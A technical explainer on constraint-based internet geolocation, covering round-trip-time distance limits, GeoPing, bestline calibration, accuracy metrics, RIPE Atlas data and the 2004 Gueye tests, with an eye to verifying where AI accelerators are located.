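# Constraint-based internet geolocation: methods, measured accuracy and lessons for locating AI accelerators

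## Landmarks, round-trip times and what counts as a correct location

Internet geolocation estimates where a computer is from its IP address, the number other machines use to reach it. Websites use it to choose a language, sell local advertising or block films they may not show in a given country, and security teams use it to flag logins from unexpected places. Proposals to verify the location of AI accelerators (the chips that train and run large AI models) would use it for a harder task, because the owner of the machine may have a reason to mislead. Constraint-based geolocation is a family of methods, the first from 2004, that time messages between the computer and many others in known places. Each time sets a maximum distance from one of those places, and the computer must be within all of these distances.

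### Addresses and databases

A fixed-line telephone number used to indicate its location through a country code, an area code and often some digits for the local exchange. IP addresses have no such structure, as *Where are you?* (2025) explains. It was published by APNIC, one of five regional registries that hand out blocks of addresses. A registry records the postal address of the organisation that holds a block, but the organisation's machines may be somewhere else. *An Investigation of Geographic Mapping Techniques for Internet Hosts* (Padmanabhan and Subramanian, 2001) describes an extreme case, in which the American registry returned Cambridge, Massachusetts, for all of the nearly 17 million addresses that begin with the number 4, because a single network company held them under one entry. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which the African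 registry had assigned a block to an organisation with an address in Burkina Faso, but a server using that block was in Ashburn, Virginia. Such mismatches are rare at the very coarse scale of continents, where about 98% of the blocks tested in *WHEREIS* were consistent with their registration.

Location databases, which companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo sell, start from the registry records and refine them. They use host names, for example, because network operators often put a city or an airport code in the name of a router, a machine that forwards traffic. These codes follow no standard. Padmanabhan and Subramanian found at least 12 for Chicago, and warned that a naive search would place a machine named "charlotte" in North Carolina when it was at a university in San Diego. Operators also publish geofeeds, text files that give a country, region and city for each of their address blocks.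 An operator can sign a geofeed cryptographically, but the signature proves only who made the statement, which is a serious weakness where the operator profits from a false answer. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) raised this concern about virtual private networks (VPNs), services that relay their customers' traffic through servers elsewhere and may be able to manipulate the information the databases rely on.

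Companies also use "location" to mean different things. According to APNIC, MaxMind tries to locate the person using a device, while Akamai, which delivers web content from servers near its users, wants to find the point where traffic enters the public internet. For someone using a VPN, the two can be on different continents.

Active measurement sends messages over the network and infers a location from how long the replies take. The machine being located is called the target, and the machines in known places that exchange timed messages with it are called landmarks. This method locates the machine that replies, even if its user is somewhere else.

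The two approaches now overlap. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026), by Marques and Gasser, who both work for IPinfo, lists delay measurements among the inputs of commercial databases. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes IPinfo's own network of more than 1,300 measuring servers in 170 countries. A database entry can be based on delay measurements, a location reported by the operator, or a mixture, and vendors don't disclose exactly how they produce their entries.

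### What a round trip contains

The timed message is usually a "ping", a short packet of data that prompts an immediate reply. The landmark records when it sends the packet and when the reply arrives. The difference is the round-trip time (RTT), measured in milliseconds (ms). Both times come from the landmark's clock, so the two machines' clocks don't need to be synchronized.

An RTT has four components. Propagation is the time the signal spends travelling along the cables. Transmission is the time a machine needs to put all the bits of the packet onto a link, which is noticeable only on slow links. Processing is the time each router takes to read the destination and choose the next link. Queuing is the time the packet waits behind other traffic. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2004), which introduced the constraint-based method, groups these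 into a delay that is fixed for a given path (propagation, transmission and the minimum processing) and a delay that varies from packet to packet (queuing and any extra processing).

The varying part of the delay can only lengthen a round trip, so researchers send many pings and keep the smallest RTT. Padmanabhan and Subramanian found that the minimum generally stopped falling after 10 to 15 samples. Repeated pings can't remove the fixed part, such as the delay added by a dial-up line or a satellite hop, because it is present in every sample.

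### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two thirds as fast in the glass of an optical fibre, so roughly 200 km per millisecond. Let *d* be the great-circle distance between landmark and target, the shortest path over the Earth's surface. The message must cover at least *d* on the way out and at least *d* on the way back:

RTT ≥ 2*d* / (200 km per ms), and therefore *d* ≤ 100 km × RTT in ms.

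A target that answers in 10 ms is at most 1,000 km away. This limit holds even if the reply takes a different route from the ping, which is common. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (Nosyk, Tashiro et al., 2025) compared routes in both directions between hundreds of measuring machines and found that only 21% had the same number of steps each way.

Applying the rule to the smallest round-trip time gives the tightest distance limit. If five pings take 23, 19, 41, 18 and 18 ms, the smallest gives a limit of 1,800 km. Their mean, 23.8 ms, would give 2,380 km, and the extra 580 km would come only from traffic.

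*Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) uses a slightly higher speed in fibre, 204 km per millisecond, so one millisecond of RTT corresponds to about 102 km. The choice of speed matters little for coarse questions. When Beverly and colleagues reran their continental analysis with the speed of light in a vacuum, the number of fully consistent address blocks rose by about 0.1%. The fibre limit can fail for satellites that pass signals to one another by laser, because the signals travel through a vacuum and can beat any cable over a long distance. For that reason, Izhikevich, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations*, removed machines connected through the Starlink satellite network before testing others against the fibre limit.

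For ordinary cable connections the limit is safe but loose, since packets hardly ever follow the great circle. Companies lay cables where they have permission and access, and operators choose routes more for capacity than for speed. Weinberg and colleagues note that detours can add thousands of kilometres. In the three research networks that *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) examined, fibre routes were much longer than the shortest surface distance, while roads between the same places came close to it. The same paper puts the minimum ping at about 3.2 times what light would need in a vacuum. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule of thumb from earlier measurement campaigns that internet delay is about 2.1 times the line-of-sight distance divided by the speed of light in fibre. The two figures agree, because light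 travels about 1.5 times faster in a vacuum than in fibre, and 3.2 divided by 1.5 is about 2.1.

For two machines 500 km apart, the smallest possible RTT is 5 ms and a typical one is 10.5 ms. Under the rule, an RTT of 10.5 ms means only that the target is within 1,050 km. The resulting circle on the map has more than four times the area it would have if the cable ran straight.

Padmanabhan and Subramanian were more optimistic in 2001, finding that most paths between American universities were nearly direct. But they calculated the length of each path by adding up the straight-line distances between the routers they could locate, ignoring the rest, so their totals left out any detours the cables took between them.

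### Shortest ping and GeoPing

The simplest method is shortest ping, which measures the RTT from every landmark to the target and reports the location of the landmark with the lowest RTT. It works very well when a landmark is close to the target. In the 2001 measurements, more than 90% of the machines that answered within 5 ms were within 50 km of the landmark, although the fibre rule would have allowed 500 km. The method is of little use when no landmark is nearby. If the lowest RTT is 30 ms, the target could be up to 3,000 km from the reported location.

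GeoPing, which Padmanabhan and Subramanian introduced in the same paper, can also use distant landmarks. They first looked for a formula to convert delay into distance, but gave up. For delays above 40 ms, a distance estimate needed a margin of at least 300 to 400 km to be right 70% of the time. GeoPing avoids the conversion by treating a set of delays as a signature of a place. It works in three steps.

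1. Each of *N* landmarks measures its minimum RTT to a list of reference machines in known places. Every reference machine then has a delay vector (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), one number per landmark.
2. The same landmarks measure their minimum RTTs to the target, which gives a vector (*d*′₁, …, *d*′ₙ).
3. The method picks the reference machine for which √[(*d*₁ − *d*′₁)² + … + (*d*ₙ − *d*′ₙ)²] is smallest, and reports that machine's location.

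In an invented example, landmarks in Seattle, Dallas and Boston measure delays of 52, 8 and 46 ms to a reference machine in Austin, and 48, 18 and 30 ms to one in St. Louis. Their delays to the target are 50, 10 and 44 ms. The target's delay vector is 3.5 ms from Austin's and 16.2 ms from St. Louis's, so GeoPing places the target in Austin.

Padmanabhan and Subramanian tested up to 14 landmarks, all but one on a university campus, with 265 university web servers in 44 US states. Each server was the target in turn, with its own entry removed from the list. Seven to nine landmarks gave the best results, and using more made the results slightly worse. With seven landmarks, a quarter of the estimates were within about 150 km of the target.

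Suppose the target in the example was in San Antonio, about 120 km from Austin, and the list had no machine there. The method could not return San Antonio, even with more pings or better clocks. Shortest ping has the same defect. Gueye and colleagues describe this as a discrete space of answers: the method can return only the locations of its known machines (in later versions of GeoPing, the landmarks themselves serve as the reference list). If two known machines are 400 km apart and the target is halfway between them, either answer is 200 km off even with perfect measurements. Neither method gives a margin of error. Their 2004 method was meant to fix both faults by drawing a disc around each landmark and reporting the area where all the discs overlap, which can be anywhere on the map.

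### Error distance, area and coverage

Once a method reports an area as well as a point, there is more than one way to be right. The area that satisfies all the distance limits is the feasible region, and studies in this field score methods on three quantities:

- Error distance is the distance between the single point a method reports, often the centre of the feasible region, and the target's true location. Studies usually give the median over many targets.
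- The area of the feasible region, in square kilometres, shows how precise the answer is.
- Coverage is the share of targets whose true location lies inside the feasible region.

A method can do well on one of these and fail on another. Suppose two methods locate the same hundred targets and report a circular region around each chosen point. Each method's error and radius are constant across the targets.

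| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Error distance | 40 km | 200 km |
| Radius of the region | 30 km | 300 km |
| Area of the region | 2,800 km² | 283,000 km² |
| Coverage | 0% | 100% |

Method A has a fifth of Method B's error and a hundredth of its area, but its region never contains the target. It is the better method for choosing the language of a web page, but it is dangerous for checking a claim about which country a machine is in. Suppose a machine is 5 km inside a border and Method A places it 40 km away, on the other side. Method A's whole region then lies in the neighbouring country, and an honest owner appears to have lied. Method B's region would straddle the border, so the result would be inconclusive but would not falsely implicate the owner. High coverage is easy to achieve if area is ignored, since a region covering the whole Earth always contains the target.

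The pattern also appeared in practice when Weinberg and colleagues compared four methods. The centres of the regions were about equally far from the true locations for all four, but the method with by far the largest regions also had by far the best coverage.

### PlanetLab and RIPE Atlas

All three scores require ground truth, meaning targets whose locations are known independently. Landmarks need known locations too, and researchers have mostly drawn both targets and landmarks from a few shared networks. One of these was PlanetLab, a testbed of servers that universities and research laboratories ran for one another's experiments. Its machines had well-documented locations and unusually good connections, and Weinberg and colleagues suspect that the good connections made methods tested there look more accurate than they really were.

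RIPE Atlas, which the European registry RIPE NCC has run since 2010, is much larger and more varied. By April 2026 it had 14,405 active devices in 183 countries, according to Izhikevich and colleagues. Volunteers host most of the devices, called probes, on their own networks, many probably at home. A smaller number, called anchors, are at internet providers, exchange points and cloud companies. Anchors must answer pings, and they measure one another continuously. Nosyk and colleagues counted 810 connected anchors in February 2024. The results of the pings between anchors are public, so anyone can study how delay relates to distance between hundreds of places without taking new measurements.

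The probes are still unevenly distributed. Germany and the United States together hosted 28% of them in 2024, and 32 countries had only one each. Mobile networks account for about 1% of probes, according to *Lost in the Prefix* (2026). Heavy use of a probe can also distort its timing. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which simultaneous measurements on one probe added milliseconds of delay, and each millisecond corresponds to 100 km of distance.

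The recorded locations can also be wrong. A probe's host places a pin on a map, which the platform shifts by up to 1 km for privacy, and must update it when the probe moves. Izhikevich and colleagues checked these pins against delays to the root servers of the domain name system, which are carefully managed machines around the world. They flagged a probe if root servers run by at least two different operators replied faster than fibre allows for the recorded distance, even with 100 km of leeway. Between January 2019 and April 2026, 731 probes (2.4%) failed this check, and about half of those were probably at least 1,000 km from their pins. One probe pinned in Germany reached servers in Bangkok in under 10 ms, and its host eventually moved the pin to Brunei. The true share of misplaced probes must be higher, because a small displacement would not make replies seem faster than fibre allows.

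A probe with the wrong recorded location centres a distance limit on the wrong spot when it is used as a landmark, and makes a correct estimate look wrong when it is used as a target. Some probes' hosts never set a location, so the platform looked one up in a commercial database. Marques and Gasser excluded these probes when they tested four such databases, keeping 13,546 of 17,773, because otherwise they would have judged the databases partly against their own data.

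## How constraint-based geolocation turns delays into a region

Multilateration finds a position from its distances to several known points. In the Global Positioning System (GPS), a receiver times the signals from several satellites, converts the times into distances, and computes the one place that fits them all. Gueye and colleagues believed in 2004 that nobody had yet tried this on internet hosts, and they suggested that inaccurate distances were the reason. Errors in GPS distances are negligible because the satellites carry atomic clocks, but a distance estimated from an internet delay can be wrong by hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Gueye and colleagues published a journal version of their method in 2006.

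They got round the problem by using delays only as upper limits on distance. This works because distortions can only make a real round trip longer than the time light in fibre would need along the great circle. They took 1 ms of RTT per 100 km from *Scale-free behavior of the Internet global performance*, by the physicists Percacci and Vespignani (2002), who also put the processing delay at 50 to 250 microseconds per router, or a few milliseconds over a typical path.

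An upper limit on the distance between a landmark and the target is still correct if it overestimates that distance. Limits from several landmarks in different directions can together confine the target to a much smaller area than any one of them alone, and that area contains the target as long as every limit is correct. Most of the algorithm is designed to lower the limits without putting any of them below the actual distance.

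### Fitting the bestline

Earlier researchers had plotted delay against distance and fitted a least-squares line, which runs through the middle of the points. That line can't give upper limits on distance, because many points lie below it, and for those it gives a distance shorter than the true one. Averages are also a poor guide to any particular connection, as Percacci and Vespignani concluded from two years of monthly ping records for 3,353 pairs of machines, mostly at universities and research centres. Delays between pairs about the same distance apart differed by up to a factor of 100. The lower edge of the points is easier to interpret, because it marks the shortest delay observed at each distance.

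Gueye and colleagues therefore fit a line to the lower edge of each landmark's measurements. Each landmark pings all the others, whose locations are known. Each pair gives one point on a graph, with the distance in kilometres as *x* and the delay in milliseconds as *y*. The landmark's bestline is the line *y* = *mx* + *b* that lies below all of its points and as close to them as possible. The slope *m* is the delay each extra kilometre adds. The intercept *b*, which Gueye and colleagues call localized delay, is the delay present at any distance, for example because of a slow access line.

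Finding the line is a linear programming problem, which means minimising a sum while a set of linear inequalities holds. Let *g*ᵢⱼ be the distance from landmark *i* to landmark *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ the delay between them. Landmark *i* needs the *m*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ that

minimise Σⱼ (*d*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢ*g*ᵢⱼ − *b*ᵢ)

subject to

- *d*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢ*g*ᵢⱼ − *b*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every other landmark *j*,
- *b*ᵢ ≥ 0,
- *m*ᵢ ≥ 0.01 ms per km.

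Each term of the sum is the vertical gap between a point and the line. The first condition keeps the line below every point, and the second rules out negative delays. The number in the third condition is the slope of the baseline, *y* = 0.01*x*, which gives the round-trip delay for a signal travelling in a straight line at the speed of light in fibre.

For example, a landmark might measure delays of 5, 13, 17 and 28 ms to four other landmarks that are 200, 600, 1,000 and 1,500 km away. Its bestline passes through the first and third points. The slope is (17 − 5)/(1,000 − 200) = 0.015 ms per km, and the intercept is 5 − 0.015 × 200 = 2 ms. The line is 2 ms below the measured delay at 600 km and 3.5 ms below it at 1,500 km. These gaps add up to 5.5 ms, the smallest total possible for a permitted line.

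The measurements at 600 and 1,500 km could have been much slower without changing the result. A bestline usually touches just two points, so a landmark's two most favourable measurements determine its whole model of the network. Weinberg and colleagues show an example from a RIPE Atlas anchor, where the line touches two points and lies below all the others. Its slope is about 0.021 ms of RTT per kilometre, which corresponds to a signal speed of 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the speed of light in fibre.

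The network changes, so the landmarks repeat their measurements from time to time and fit new lines. Gueye and colleagues call this self-calibration. No one has to enter a model of the network by hand, and each landmark's line reflects its own connections.

### From a delay to a disc, and from discs to a region

To locate a target, each landmark measures its delay *d* to it and reads the bestline backwards:

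distance limit = (*d* − *b*)/*m*.

For a delay of 20 ms, the bestline above gives a limit of (20 − 2)/0.015 = 1,200 km, while the baseline gives 20/0.01 = 2,000 km. The bestline's limit is never larger than the baseline's, because its intercept is at least zero and its slope is at least 0.01, the slope of the baseline.

Each landmark's distance limit is the radius of a disc around that landmark, and the feasible region is the area that all the discs share. Discs are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a disc stays inside it, and any overlap of convex shapes is also convex. The feasible region is therefore always a single piece without holes.

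The region's edge consists of circular arcs, which makes its area awkward to compute. Gueye and colleagues replace it with a polygon. They find all the points where two circles cross, keep those that lie within every disc, and join them with straight lines. If the corners in order around the polygon are (*x*₀, *y*₀), (*x*₁, *y*₁) and so on, returning to the first at the end, then

*A* = ½ Σ (*x*ₙ*y*ₙ₊₁ − *x*ₙ₊₁*y*ₙ)

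is its area, and its centroid, or centre of mass, has the coordinates

*c*ₓ = (1/6*A*) Σ (*x*ₙ + *x*ₙ₊₁)(*x*ₙ*y*ₙ₊₁ − *x*ₙ₊₁*y*ₙ)

*c*ᵧ = (1/6*A*) Σ (*y*ₙ + *y*ₙ₊₁)(*x*ₙ*y*ₙ₊₁ − *x*ₙ₊₁*y*ₙ).

The method uses the region's centroid as its point estimate. Gueye and colleagues regard the region as the real answer and the centroid as a reasonable guess within it. They also treat the region's area as a measure of confidence, with a smaller area indicating higher confidence.

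The formulas don't cover every case. If only two crossing points lie within every disc, the polygon is a line with no area, so the centroid formula divides by zero. If one small disc lies entirely within all the others, no crossing point lies within every disc. Weinberg and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm without access to the original program, and reported that they had to fill gaps in the published description.

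Another difficulty is that a delay below the intercept gives a negative distance. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Ye, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) uses the baseline in such cases, which means that a faster reply can give a looser limit. With an intercept of 2 ms and a slope of 0.015 ms per km, a reply after 2.3 ms puts the target within 20 km, while a reply after 1.9 ms puts it within 190 km. The fibre limit for the 2.3 ms reply is 230 km, so the 20 km limit depends entirely on the calibration. The paper also replaces the polygon with a search over a grid for points that lie within every disc.

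### Three landmarks and a target

In this example, three landmarks are on a flat map at (0, 0), (800, 0) and (400, 700), with coordinates in kilometres east and north. The target is at (400, 200), 447 km from each of the first two landmarks and 500 km from the third. All three have the bestline from the calibration above, with *m* = 0.015 and *b* = 2, and they measure delays to the target of 9.5, 9.5 and 10.25 ms.

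The first two distance limits are (9.5 − 2)/0.015 = 500 km, and the third is (10.25 − 2)/0.015 = 550 km. Each is about 50 km longer than the true distance, so the target is inside all three discs. The discs overlap in a rounded triangle with corners at (400, 300), (325, 155) and (475, 155). The centroid of the polygon joining these corners is at (400, 203), 3 km from the target. This accuracy is partly luck, because a target with the same three limits could be anywhere in the region, including the top corner, which is 97 km from the centroid.

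The region covers about 12,900 km², a little less than Northern Ireland. The polygon is smaller, at 10,900 km², because its straight sides cut off the bulges of the arcs.

With the baseline, the same delays give radii of 950, 950 and 1,025 km. The three discs overlap in a region of about 980,000 km², roughly the area of Egypt and 76 times the area of the bestline region. The whole gain in precision from using bestlines comes from calibrating with delays measured between the landmarks.

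Calibration helps less when all routes to a target pass through one place. Gueye and colleagues found an example in Portugal. In their European data, the delay from every other landmark to the machine in Porto looked like the delay to the one in Lisbon plus 5 ms, apparently because all of Porto's traffic went through the Lisbon area. When they treated Porto as the target, the discs overlapped in a rough circle around Lisbon of about 57,000 km², nearly two thirds of the country. Another landmark in Germany or Italy would not have shrunk this region much, since its packets would have taken the same last stretch from Lisbon. Slow access at the target also enlarges every disc, because it adds the same delay to every measurement. In both cases the region is large but still contains the target.

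### What physics guarantees and what calibration assumes

The baseline disc, which is based on the speed of light in fibre, contains the target if the timing is accurate, the landmark's recorded position is correct, the signal travels by cable, and the reply comes from the target. The disc can miss the target when these conditions fail, particularly over short distances. When Weinberg and colleagues compared distance estimates between landmarks with the true distances, even the baseline estimates were sometimes too short for landmarks very close together. The signals can't have travelled faster than light in fibre, so the likely cause is small errors in the timing or the recorded positions. A timing error of a tenth of a millisecond changes the distance estimate by 10 km, which is negligible across a continent but matters between two machines in the same city. Percacci and Vespignani had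 left out pairs of sites less than 10 to 20 km apart because the recorded positions could be wrong by that much.

In addition to these conditions, the bestline disc requires that the path to the target be no faster, for its length, than the bestline allows. The bestline is based on the fastest paths seen during calibration, between particular machines at a particular time, so the path to a new target could physically be faster.

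The intercept can cause this kind of error because it includes delay from both ends of the calibration paths. The delay at the landmark's end will also be present when the landmark pings the target, but the target may not share the delay at the far end. If a landmark calibrates against machines on slow household connections and then pings a server in a well-connected data centre, the formula subtracts delay that wasn't in the server's reply time, which makes the disc too small.

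Ye and colleagues use 42 cloud servers to measure delays to machines that scan the internet for open ports. They use the baseline to show when a commercial database has put a scanner in an impossible place, adding a margin of 50 to 300 km for uncertainty about the server's position. They use bestlines to estimate where the scanner is.

A middle course is to use one lower speed for every path instead of a separate line for each landmark. Katz-Bassett and colleagues found that four ninths of the speed of light, or about 67 km per millisecond of RTT, is a valid limit for all but 0.04% of measured paths. Ye and colleagues mention this finding but chose not to rely on it to refute locations. The exception rate is very low, but it describes only the paths that were measured, and the next path could be an exception.

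### Silent misses and empty intersections

A distance limit shorter than the true distance is an underestimate, and a single underestimate excludes the target from the region. Weinberg and colleagues say this can easily happen when there is congestion near a landmark during calibration. The congestion increases the measured delays, which raises the landmark's bestline. After the congestion clears, the raised bestline converts new delays into distance limits that are too short. Using the smallest delay from many pings helps if the congestion is brief, but not if it lasts as long as the calibration.

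Suppose heavy traffic raises the four calibration delays of the third landmark in the example from 5, 13, 17 and 28 ms to 6, 15, 22 and 33 ms. The new bestline again passes through the first and third points. Its intercept is still 2 ms, but its slope is now 0.020. After the traffic clears, the landmark pings the target and measures 10.25 ms, as before. The formula now gives (10.25 − 2)/0.020 = 412 km, but the target is 500 km away.

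The third disc now ends 88 km north of the target. It still overlaps the other two discs in a sliver of about 114 km² just below the point (400, 300). The method reports this sliver as its region, with a point estimate 92 km from the target. Nothing in the output indicates a fault. The region is less than a hundredth of its former size, which by the method's measure means much greater confidence.

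With somewhat worse congestion, the third slope might rise to 0.022. The third disc's radius is then 375 km and its southern edge is at 325 km north, but the area shared by the other two discs reaches only 300 km north. The three discs have no point in common, so the method returns no location.

| Lines used | Third radius | Area of the region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for all three landmarks | 1,025 km | 980,000 km² | contains the target |
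| Bestlines, all with slope 0.015 | 550 km | 12,900 km² | contains the target |
| Third slope raised to 0.020 | 412 km | 114 km² | misses the target |
| Third slope raised to 0.022 | 375 km | none | no answer |

An empty intersection is much less harmful than a region that excludes the target. Gueye and colleagues consider it a strength that their method gives no location in this case, because for some uses no answer is better than a badly wrong one. But an empty intersection is not a reliable warning of error. In the example, the region excludes the target as soon as the third slope exceeds 0.0165, an error of 10%, but becomes empty only when the slope exceeds 0.0206, an error of nearly 38%. Any slope between those two values produces a wrong region without a warning. Errors in the intercept cause the same problem. If congestion adds the same delay to all of the third landmark's calibration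 measurements, the slope stays at 0.015 and the intercept rises. An extra 0.75 ms is enough to exclude the target, but the intersection doesn't become empty until the extra delay reaches 2.25 ms.

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues had delays from at least three of their servers for 62,930 scanning addresses. For 6,818 of these, or 11%, the discs had no common area. They give two typical causes. One is a path to the scanner that was faster than any path between their own 42 servers. The other is anycast, in which machines in several places share one IP address, so different servers may be timing different machines. They left these addresses without a location instead of loosening the limits. CBG++, a revised algorithm that Weinberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead discards discs that conflict with the rest.

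The share of empty intersections in the 2026 data rose from 7% for addresses seen by three or four servers to 36% for those seen by twenty or more. Each added landmark is another chance to underestimate a distance. If each disc had a 1% chance of being too small, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such disc would be 3% with three landmarks and 18% with twenty. Real errors are not independent, because an unusually fast connection at the target will make many discs too small at once, but the chance still rises with the number of landmarks. More landmarks also make the region smaller and therefore more useful. Among the addresses that got a region, the median area was that of a disc with a radius of 7,442 km for three or four servers, and 427 km for twenty or more.

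Ye and colleagues could count the empty intersections, but they couldn't count the regions that missed the scanner's true location, because they had no independent record of where the scanners were. Some of the 56,112 addresses that got a region probably have a wrong one. Underestimates emptied 11% of the intersections, and there must also be smaller underestimates that excluded the target without emptying the region.

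### The argument that misses are very unlikely

Gueye and colleagues knew about both failures and thought neither would matter in practice. They argued that all the discs would be too small only if the target had a better relationship between delay and distance than any of the landmarks, which they considered clearly unlikely with enough landmarks. If this did happen, the intersection would be empty, so the method would detect the failure.

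A silent miss requires some discs to be too small while others are large enough to leave an overlap in the wrong place. The target would therefore have to look unusually well connected from some landmarks and ordinary from the rest. They considered such a mismatch "very unlikely". They accepted that internet routes and their capacity often differ between the two directions, but doubted that the differences were large enough to cause one. They also pointed out that each landmark calibrates against all the others, so its bestline already reflects the network's imbalances at the time.

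The method's weakness is that a small imbalance can make it miss the target. In the example, the target was ordinary and two landmarks had good bestlines, but a 10% error in the third landmark's bestline was enough to cause a miss. Regular calibration keeps the bestlines up to date, but it can also introduce such an error if a landmark calibrates while the network is congested and pings the target after the network has recovered.

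In the paper's own tests on research networks, the region contained the target every time, but the test procedure guaranteed that result. The paper describes fitting the bestlines to the delays between all the machines in a data set, then treating each machine in turn as the target, using the same delays. A bestline lies on or below every point used to fit it, so for each of those machines *d* ≥ *mg* + *b*, where *g* is its true distance. Rearranging gives (*d* − *b*)/*m* ≥ *g*, which means the distance limit can't be shorter than the true distance for a machine used in the calibration, however congested the network was.

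The perfect score therefore doesn't measure how often the method would miss a new target. Gueye and colleagues claimed that misses are very unlikely, but this still needed a test on machines that the landmarks had not calibrated against. They also warned against extending their results to other parts of the internet, because their machines were in well-connected regions where delay follows distance closely.

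## The first tests, on research networks in the United States and Western Europe

To test their method, Gueye and colleagues needed the precise locations of a set of machines and the delays between them. Few data sets included both in 2003. They used two from projects that already ran measuring machines continuously, and took no new measurements.

### The two data sets

The European data came from Test Traffic Measurements, an earlier project of the registry that now runs RIPE Atlas. Most of its machines were in Europe, and Gueye and colleagues used only the 42 in Western Europe. Each had a GPS receiver, which gave its exact position. GPS also supplies accurate time, which keeps the machines' clocks in agreement so that they can measure how long a message takes in one direction. Each machine sent every other machine an average of two messages a minute from early December 2002 until February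 2003, or about 200,000 messages per pair over ten weeks.

The American data came from the Active Measurement Project of the National Laboratory for Applied Network Research (NLANR). It covered 95 machines in the continental United States, some at universities such as Washington State and Montana State. The machines measured round-trip times about once a minute, and the data set covers one day, January 30, 2003.

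For each pair of machines, the tests used the 2.5th percentile of the measured delays, meaning that only 2.5% of messages were faster. In the American data, that is roughly the 36th fastest of 1,440 round trips. Like the minimum, such a low percentile includes almost no queuing delay, but unlike the minimum, it can't be determined by a single faulty timestamp.

Each machine then served in turn as the target, with the other 41 or 94 as landmarks. Locating the machine in Brussels, for instance, meant intersecting 41 discs.

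### Errors and areas

| | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 42 | 95 |
| Median error distance | 22 km | 95 km |
| Mean error distance | 78 km | 182 km |
| 80th percentile of error distance | 134 km | 277 km |
| Median error of GeoPing-like methods | about 100 km | about 150 km |
| Area that 80% of regions stayed below | about 10,000 km² | about 100,000 km² |
| Regions under 1,000 km² | 65% | 25% |
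| Coverage | 100% | 100% |

For most of the European machines, the region was no larger than a big metropolitan area. The American regions were often the size of a state. For comparison, Indiana covers slightly less than 100,000 km². In both data sets, a minority of machines had very large errors, which pulled the mean error far above the median. About eight machines in Europe were more than 134 km from their estimated positions, and about 19 in the United States were more than 277 km away.

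The constraint-based method beat the GeoPing-like methods in both regions, by a wider margin in Europe. Gueye and colleagues attribute the wider margin to the smaller number of European machines, which left the GeoPing-like methods with fewer possible answers.

The GeoPing-like results also suggest that the American test was easy. The *Internet Protocol Address (IP) Geolocation Bibliography* from CAIDA, a research centre for internet data, gives a median error of 382 km for GeoPing in its original 2001 test. A similar method had a median error of about 150 km on the 2004 data. The 2004 method used more landmarks, but the 2001 test had found no benefit beyond nine, and the 2001 version had more than twice as many reference machines to choose from. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the data. The 2001 targets were ordinary university web servers, while the 2004 targets were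 dedicated measuring machines with a full day of samples for every pair.

Gueye and colleagues also varied the number of landmarks, averaging the errors over random sets of each size. In both regions the error stopped falling at about 30 landmarks, and with 15 to 25 the best quarter of the estimates were within 100 km. The European evidence for this plateau is weak, since a set of 30 is nearly three quarters of the 41 landmarks available. Random sets are also spread over the same places as the full set, so they don't show the effect of adding landmarks near a target that had none nearby. Later researchers examined that question in replications with far larger networks.

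### Delay near the machine

Gueye and colleagues traced the large regions to two causes. The first was localized delay, which can come from congestion near a machine or from a slow access line.

The researchers looked for the effect of localized delay by using each machine as both a landmark and a target. When a machine is a landmark, the intercept of its bestline estimates its localized delay. When the same machine is a target, that delay should enlarge its region. Every machine with a large intercept also had a large region. With a bestline slope of 0.015 ms per km, an extra 10 ms of delay at the target adds 667 km to the radius of a landmark's disc.

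Some of the American machines had very large intercepts, which may explain why the American results were worse despite more than twice as many landmarks. The paper's plot of intercepts extends to 30 ms for the American machines and 5 ms for the European ones. The European delays are one-way, but that can explain only part of the difference.

Several machines had a large region despite a small intercept, so something other than their own connection was making the region large.

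### Machines hidden behind a city

Some of these cases arose because the messages from all the other landmarks passed through one place before reaching the target.

Porto, hidden behind Lisbon, was the clearest European case. The paper describes Porto's region, of about 57,000 km², as a relatively large circle around Lisbon. That can't be quite right if the region contained Porto, because a circle of that area centred on Lisbon has a radius of 135 km and Porto is about 275 km away. Lisbon's disc must have reached exactly as far as Porto, because Porto was one of the points that determined Lisbon's bestline. That disc covers nearly 240,000 km², so the discs of the other landmarks must have cut away about three quarters of it.

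In the United States, the delay from every other landmark to the machine in Pullman, in eastern Washington, was about the delay to the Seattle machine plus 10 ms. For the machine in Bozeman, Montana, it was the delay to Seattle plus 15 ms. Separate evidence came from traceroute, a tool that lists the routers a message passes through, which showed traffic to both machines going through the Seattle area.

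A ping from Chicago to Bozeman that goes through Seattle travels at least 3,700 km to reach a machine 1,900 km away. To shrink the region, a landmark would have to reach Bozeman by another route, or be close enough for its disc to be small despite the detour. Gueye and colleagues suggested a second round of measurements from landmarks inside the first region, but left this for future work, along with automatic ways to detect localized delay and shared paths.

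None of the regions in these tests excluded the target, which would have been the more dangerous failure, but the test procedure made that outcome impossible.

### What the design could not show

Gueye and colleagues removed each target from the set of landmarks that located it, but apparently not from the data used to fit the bestlines. The Porto case supports this reading, because Porto's own delay helped to fix the line used to locate Porto from Lisbon. Standard leave-one-out testing would also exclude each target from the fitting, so that the model is scored only on data it has not seen.

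A real leave-one-out test would probably have produced many misses. A bestline usually touches two points, so the 42 European lines touched up to 84 points, an average of up to two per target. Removing a machine whose point lies on a line usually lets that line rise above the point, which makes the disc for that machine too small to contain it.

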